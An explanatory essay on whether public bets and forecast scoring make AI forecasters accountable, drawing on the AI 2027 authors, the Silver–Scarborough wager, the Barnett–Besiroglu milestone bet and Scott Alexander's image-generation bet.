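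Kokotajlo and Erdil would both expect to gain from a bet at any odds between their two probabilities. If Kokotajlo's probability is 50% and Erdil's is 20%, they could bet at 35%, with Kokotajlo staking $35 and Erdil staking $65. Kokotajlo would expect to gain 50% of $65 minus 50% of $35, which is $15. Erdil would expect to gain 80% of $35 minus 20% of $65, which is also $15.

Paying up front would work here too. Erdil would pay Kokotajlo $65 now, and Kokotajlo would pay back $100 in 2029 if there had been no explosion. The gains and losses are the same as before, except that Erdil goes without his $65 for two years. At the 5% a year that Grilo assumed for shares, that costs him about $7, so he would still expect to make a profit.

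Kokotajlo and Erdil are not known to have made a bet. They would first have to agree on what they were betting about. Patel's summary refers to AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, but Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a runaway speed-up in AI research over "the next three years", which runs to late 2029. People can settle such details quickly when they want to. The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* used X to agree on their $300,000 wager in two days. Kokotajlo and Erdil may not have felt much need for a bet. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that even a 20% chance was high enough to call for a serious plan.

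## Does betting make forecasters accountable and better calibrated?

The best-known argument for public betting came out of a dispute over the 2012 American presidential election. Nate Silver, a statistician whose blog appeared on the New York Times website, gave Barack Obama a roughly 75–80% chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough insisted that the race was a toss-up and called anyone who thought otherwise a joke. *Score This One for Nate Silver* (Rieder, 2012) recounts that Silver proposed a bet in which Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would do so if Mitt Romney won. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough suggested that they both donate regardless of who won, and Silver doubled the stake.

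Margaret Sullivan, the public editor who assessed the newspaper's journalism, called the offer a bad idea. She thought it was inappropriate for a Times journalist and would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to sway the election.

The economist Alex Tabarrok answered her in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), arguing that people who talk without caring about the truth will lose more money on bets than people who know their subject, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He added that a bet could make Silver more impartial. If Silver believed his own figure, he should accept either side at the matching odds of three or four to one, and a coin toss could decide which. The Times could bet part of his salary this way and keep the side secret until after the election. Silver would then have a strong financial reason to get the probability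 right and none to prefer either candidate.

This answers Sullivan well, but it defends a different bet from the one Silver offered. Silver proposed even odds, at which someone who gives Obama an 80% chance would bet only on Obama. CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) judged that Sullivan was probably right on this narrow point, but called the affair a tempest in a teapot. Rieder replied that backing a prediction with cash is no more partisan than publishing it, and that Silver's reputation already depended on his accuracy.

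Tabarrok's two-sided bet would also reveal more about the AI 2027 authors' beliefs. When Kokotajlo accepts an even bet that something will happen by 2028, onlookers learn only that he probably thinks it more than 50% likely. Offering to bet on the event at a break-even probability of 45%, and against it at 55%, would make sense only if his own probability lay between the two. There is no sign that any of the authors has made such an offer, or that a critic has asked for one.

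### Is $100 enough to keep anyone honest?

Caplan, who made the end-of-the-world bet with Yudkowsky, wanted betting to become a norm among people who comment on public affairs. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he defended Tabarrok and the economist Robin Hanson, who by his summary both believe that bets are a very good way to discover what people think and who is right. Caplan worried that writers who exaggerate and stay vague far outnumber careful ones. He hoped that being expected to bet would quiet the exaggerators.

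Tyler Cowen, who shares a blog with Tabarrok, feared that a betting norm would amount to a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan conceded that the norm might discourage thinking out loud, then narrowed this to people who think out loud and refuse to back down when corrected. AI 2027 is a hard case for him because, under a strict betting norm, its authors would have had to leave out the details they thought unlikely or attach odds to every paragraph.

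Cowen also thought that small bets reveal little. In the exchange collected with Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he compared them to cheering for a sports team, since the winner gains mostly pride. He would judge what people believe by how they use their money and time. By that standard, Kokotajlo's decision to run an organisation devoted to forecasting AI is far better evidence of his beliefs than a $100 bet.

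Tabarrok replied that even small bets change what people say, and gave small-stakes prediction markets as evidence. He also quoted the blogger Adam Ozimek, who had noticed that many blog posts convey an attitude without making any particular claim. A writer has to make a specific claim to agree on a bet. This seems the strongest argument for betting, and it applies whatever the stake, as long as the terms are clear. The AI 2027 team got little of this benefit from its bet with Kulveit, which does not define accuracy.

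People can also bet for reasons unrelated to belief. The economist Noah Smith once made bets with two people, arranged so that he couldn't lose. *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* repeats his general point that a bet's risk depends on what else the bettor owns. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of the two bettors, Remmelt, expects a crash by 2029 but treats the bet as a hedge. If the market crashes, he plans to use his winnings to organise communities against the weakened AI companies.

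A commenter there preferred large stakes because small ones allow "cheap signaling", but large stakes make hedging more worthwhile. The $100 Basch bet could easily be cheap publicity, but it is too small to insure anyone against much, so hedging is an unlikely motive. A bet of tens of thousands of dollars would be an expensive way to get publicity but useful as insurance.

Silence in response to a bet offer doesn't prove much either. Caplan complained on Twitter that getting people who are wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth" (quoted in Econlib, 2013). Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, mostly sided with the bettors but conceded that someone as prominent as Cowen must find the flow of challenges exhausting. The AI 2027 team, with its many offers, was in much the same position.

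Kokotajlo and Lifland don't seem to have published an argument for betting in particular. They do give a reason for making precise predictions, which applies whether or not anyone bets. In their grading of the scenario, they say they put so much work into "concrete, falsifiable predictions" because checking them against events gives them another way to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

### What a few bets can prove

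Suppose the AI 2027 authors give an event a 55% chance and a critic gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the authors by 5.5 to 1 (55 / 10). If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the critic by only 2 to 1, because the critic gave that result 90% and the authors gave it 45%. An onlooker who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should now put about 85% on the authors' forecast in the first case, and about 67% on the critic's in the second.

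An even $100 bet pays the same amount in both cases, so the payment doesn't reflect how different they are. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias similarly complained that even bets are worse for intellectual life than prediction markets, which pay more to someone who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong.

By the same arithmetic, Silver's bet could have settled little. By the day after he offered it, Silver gave Obama about an 81% chance of winning, while Scarborough's "toss-up" implied 50%. Obama's win therefore favoured Silver's forecast by about 1.6 to 1, and Silver's reputation rested on much more than that one result.

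Evidence from independent bets multiplies. If the authors give an event a 55% chance, the critic gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the critic 2 to 1. If three unrelated events with those odds all fail to happen, it favors the critic 8 to 1. Three bets on the same intelligence explosion would favor the critic only 2 to 1 if it didn't happen, because they all depend on one event.

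Caplan accepts that one bet proves little, but he argued on Econlib (2017) that a record of bets proves more, just as a tennis ranking is better evidence than one match. He had won 14 out of 14 bets. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of that would have been 1 in 16,384. But his readers pointed out that he chose which bets to make, and that the bets covered many different subjects. He had written on Econlib (2016) that his method was to look at the numbers and bet against people who say "This time it's different."

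Someone who always bets that things will continue as normal can have a perfect record until the first exception. This is a sensible way to win bets, but it is little help in finding out whether AI 2027 is right, because the dispute is over its claim that AI will be an exception.

A winning record doesn't show good calibration. If a bettor gave each of 14 independent bets a 70% chance and won them all, the result would suggest that the figure was too low, since 14 straight wins would happen less than 1% of the time if 70% were right. To test calibration, onlookers need the stated probabilities and results of many bets.

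The AI 2027 team has confirmed two bets, which is too few to show whether its forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says that each of a series of independent events is 60% likely, while a sceptic suspects the figure is 40%. The obvious test is whether more than half of the events happen. With three events, this test picks the right answer about 65% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. It is right about 85% of the time with 25 events, and 95% of the time with about 65.

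### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

An older bet on AI timelines shows what a loss can do to a forecaster. In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought this strongly overstated, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed them:

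- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion worth of computing.
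- A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet at close to human speed, without breakages.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. For 2030, they asked for three-to-one odds in their favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500.

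Commenters objected that the odds didn't match the dispute. Helm-Burger needed at least a 75% chance of winning to break even, while the post being challenged had claimed only a little over 30%. Barnett answered that his milestones were much easier than AGI, so a believer in short timelines should have given them a far higher probability. He also admitted that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so his acceptance was not a prediction that he would win.

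Within months, an AI system from Google scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He also learned that a small, outdated model had set the old record. When he reviewed the full list, he found poor reasoning behind nearly every item and stood by only the one about the robot. He conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, years before either deadline.

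Barnett conceded the bet even though it wasn't yet clear that AI had met any two of the milestones. GPT-4 had passed 80% on MMLU as a whole, but perhaps not on every subject. He could have held out on such technicalities, but he said he paid early partly to avoid years of people declaring victory.

The bet worked very well for accountability, since both men paid and Barnett published a detailed account of his mistakes. Tabarrok had argued that people think more carefully when they have to bet, but Barnett looked at the MATH problems only after he had bet on them, so the bet seems to have improved his thinking mainly by embarrassing him.

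Much of the original disagreement also remained after Barnett lost. His *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gave a median of 2047 for the arrival of transformative AI, which he defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. He had previously expected a change on that scale around 2070. The bet's milestones were mostly about benchmarks, and he still thought there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy.

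Kokotajlo is not known to have commented on the bet itself. Under Barnett's later post, however, a commenter who was evidently Kokotajlo (he referred to *What 2026 Looks Like* as his own) challenged a sceptic who expected events to contradict short timelines within a few years. The sceptic went through the scenario year by year and roughly agreed with its predictions, apart from the size of the economic effects. Kokotajlo predicted that shifting criteria would still be a problem and pressed for exact limits, such as whether a chatbot with 100,000 daily paying users would count and how long a "long attention span" had to be.

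They ended with a much clearer disagreement about whether anyone would let AI act unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences. They did this without staking any money, which suggests that the useful part of betting is the negotiation beforehand.

### Alexander's five pictures

Scott Alexander's own bet had precise terms, but people still argued about it. In June 2022, image generators could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected this problem to go away soon. One of his readers, Vitor, thought solving it would require real understanding, and they bet $100.

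Alexander wrote five prompts, including the fox and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt. He would win if at least three prompts had an image that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later he declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen model refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he gave the image of a robot farmer some leeway for this. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional graders look at the pictures, and they passed only one. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later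 results:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed, and who graded them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 (Alexander); 1 of 5 (Surge) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 (Surge) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 (Alexander); Gwern agreed that he had won |

The January 2024 verdict angered prediction-market traders, who had given Alexander a 62% chance of passing by then. Even at the end, Gwern had to decide that the ball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. If results from five short prompts are this hard to judge, the superhuman coder in the Basch bet could be far harder.

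The result didn't end the argument about whether AI understands. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that it does, granted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won on the specifics. But Marcus disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered the general skill of combining parts into wholes. Alexander showed that ChatGPT still failed on a longer prompt. Cowen had once complained that betting puts winners in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of debate, and Alexander half agreed. He published a whole post of gloating but wrote that this was "probably bad form."

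### Grading the whole scenario

A bet produces one result, often after years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo instead graded all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if the world keeps up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

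AI 2027 predicted that the top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

Their overall figure of about 65%, which a preliminary analysis in July raised to about 75%, depends on how they combined these results. When they grouped the predictions by category, the averages were between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They judged the second method worse and put the lower figure in their headline, which is some evidence that they didn't choose the method to make themselves look good.

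The choice of baseline matters just as much for METR's time horizons. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the graph that was promoted, which contained an error. An unfriendly grader could reasonably insist on using the graph, since that was what most readers had seen.

The scenario's wording left them still more room for interpretation. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They acknowledged that there hadn't been much of this, but decided that the "spirit of the prediction" was correct. That may be fair, but Alexander also thought he was being fair when he judged the robot farmer. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their figures in a spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the quantitative part. An outside grader, which Alexander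 eventually used, would help with the rest.

These results could not test the authors' calibration even if they were graded perfectly. The authors gave dates and quantities in the scenario but hardly any probabilities, and they told readers that events would probably move more slowly. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore counts against the scenario but is roughly what several of its authors expected. The measures are also correlated, because a better model raises several benchmark scores at once, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent results.

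Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts as probabilities, offers something closer to a calibration test. It set up a series of questions on AI 2027's main milestones in AI capabilities, the international race and government oversight. The AI Futures team gave input on the questions, and Metaculus invited readers to suggest more.

Scoring such forecasts uses more information than a bet does. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With the earlier probabilities, the authors' 55% would score about 0.20 if the event happened and 0.30 if it didn't, while the critic's 10% would score 0.81 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't. The critic's score depends much more on the outcome because the critic is more confident. Scoring also doesn't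 require anyone to find an opponent, agree on odds or worry about collecting winnings after a catastrophe.

A drawback of the Metaculus series is that forecasters risk only their reputations. A general slowdown in AI would also decide many of the questions at once, a weakness they share with the team's own grading. The series can test the Metaculus forecasters more easily than it can test the AI 2027 authors, who don't appear to have committed to a full set of probabilities on it.

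Comparing the authors with other people on similar questions avoids some of these problems. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench score to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. The AI 2027 authors were also too optimistic about the benchmark. But the surveyed forecasters predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, whereas the scenario's figure for a single company was within about 10% of OpenAI's.
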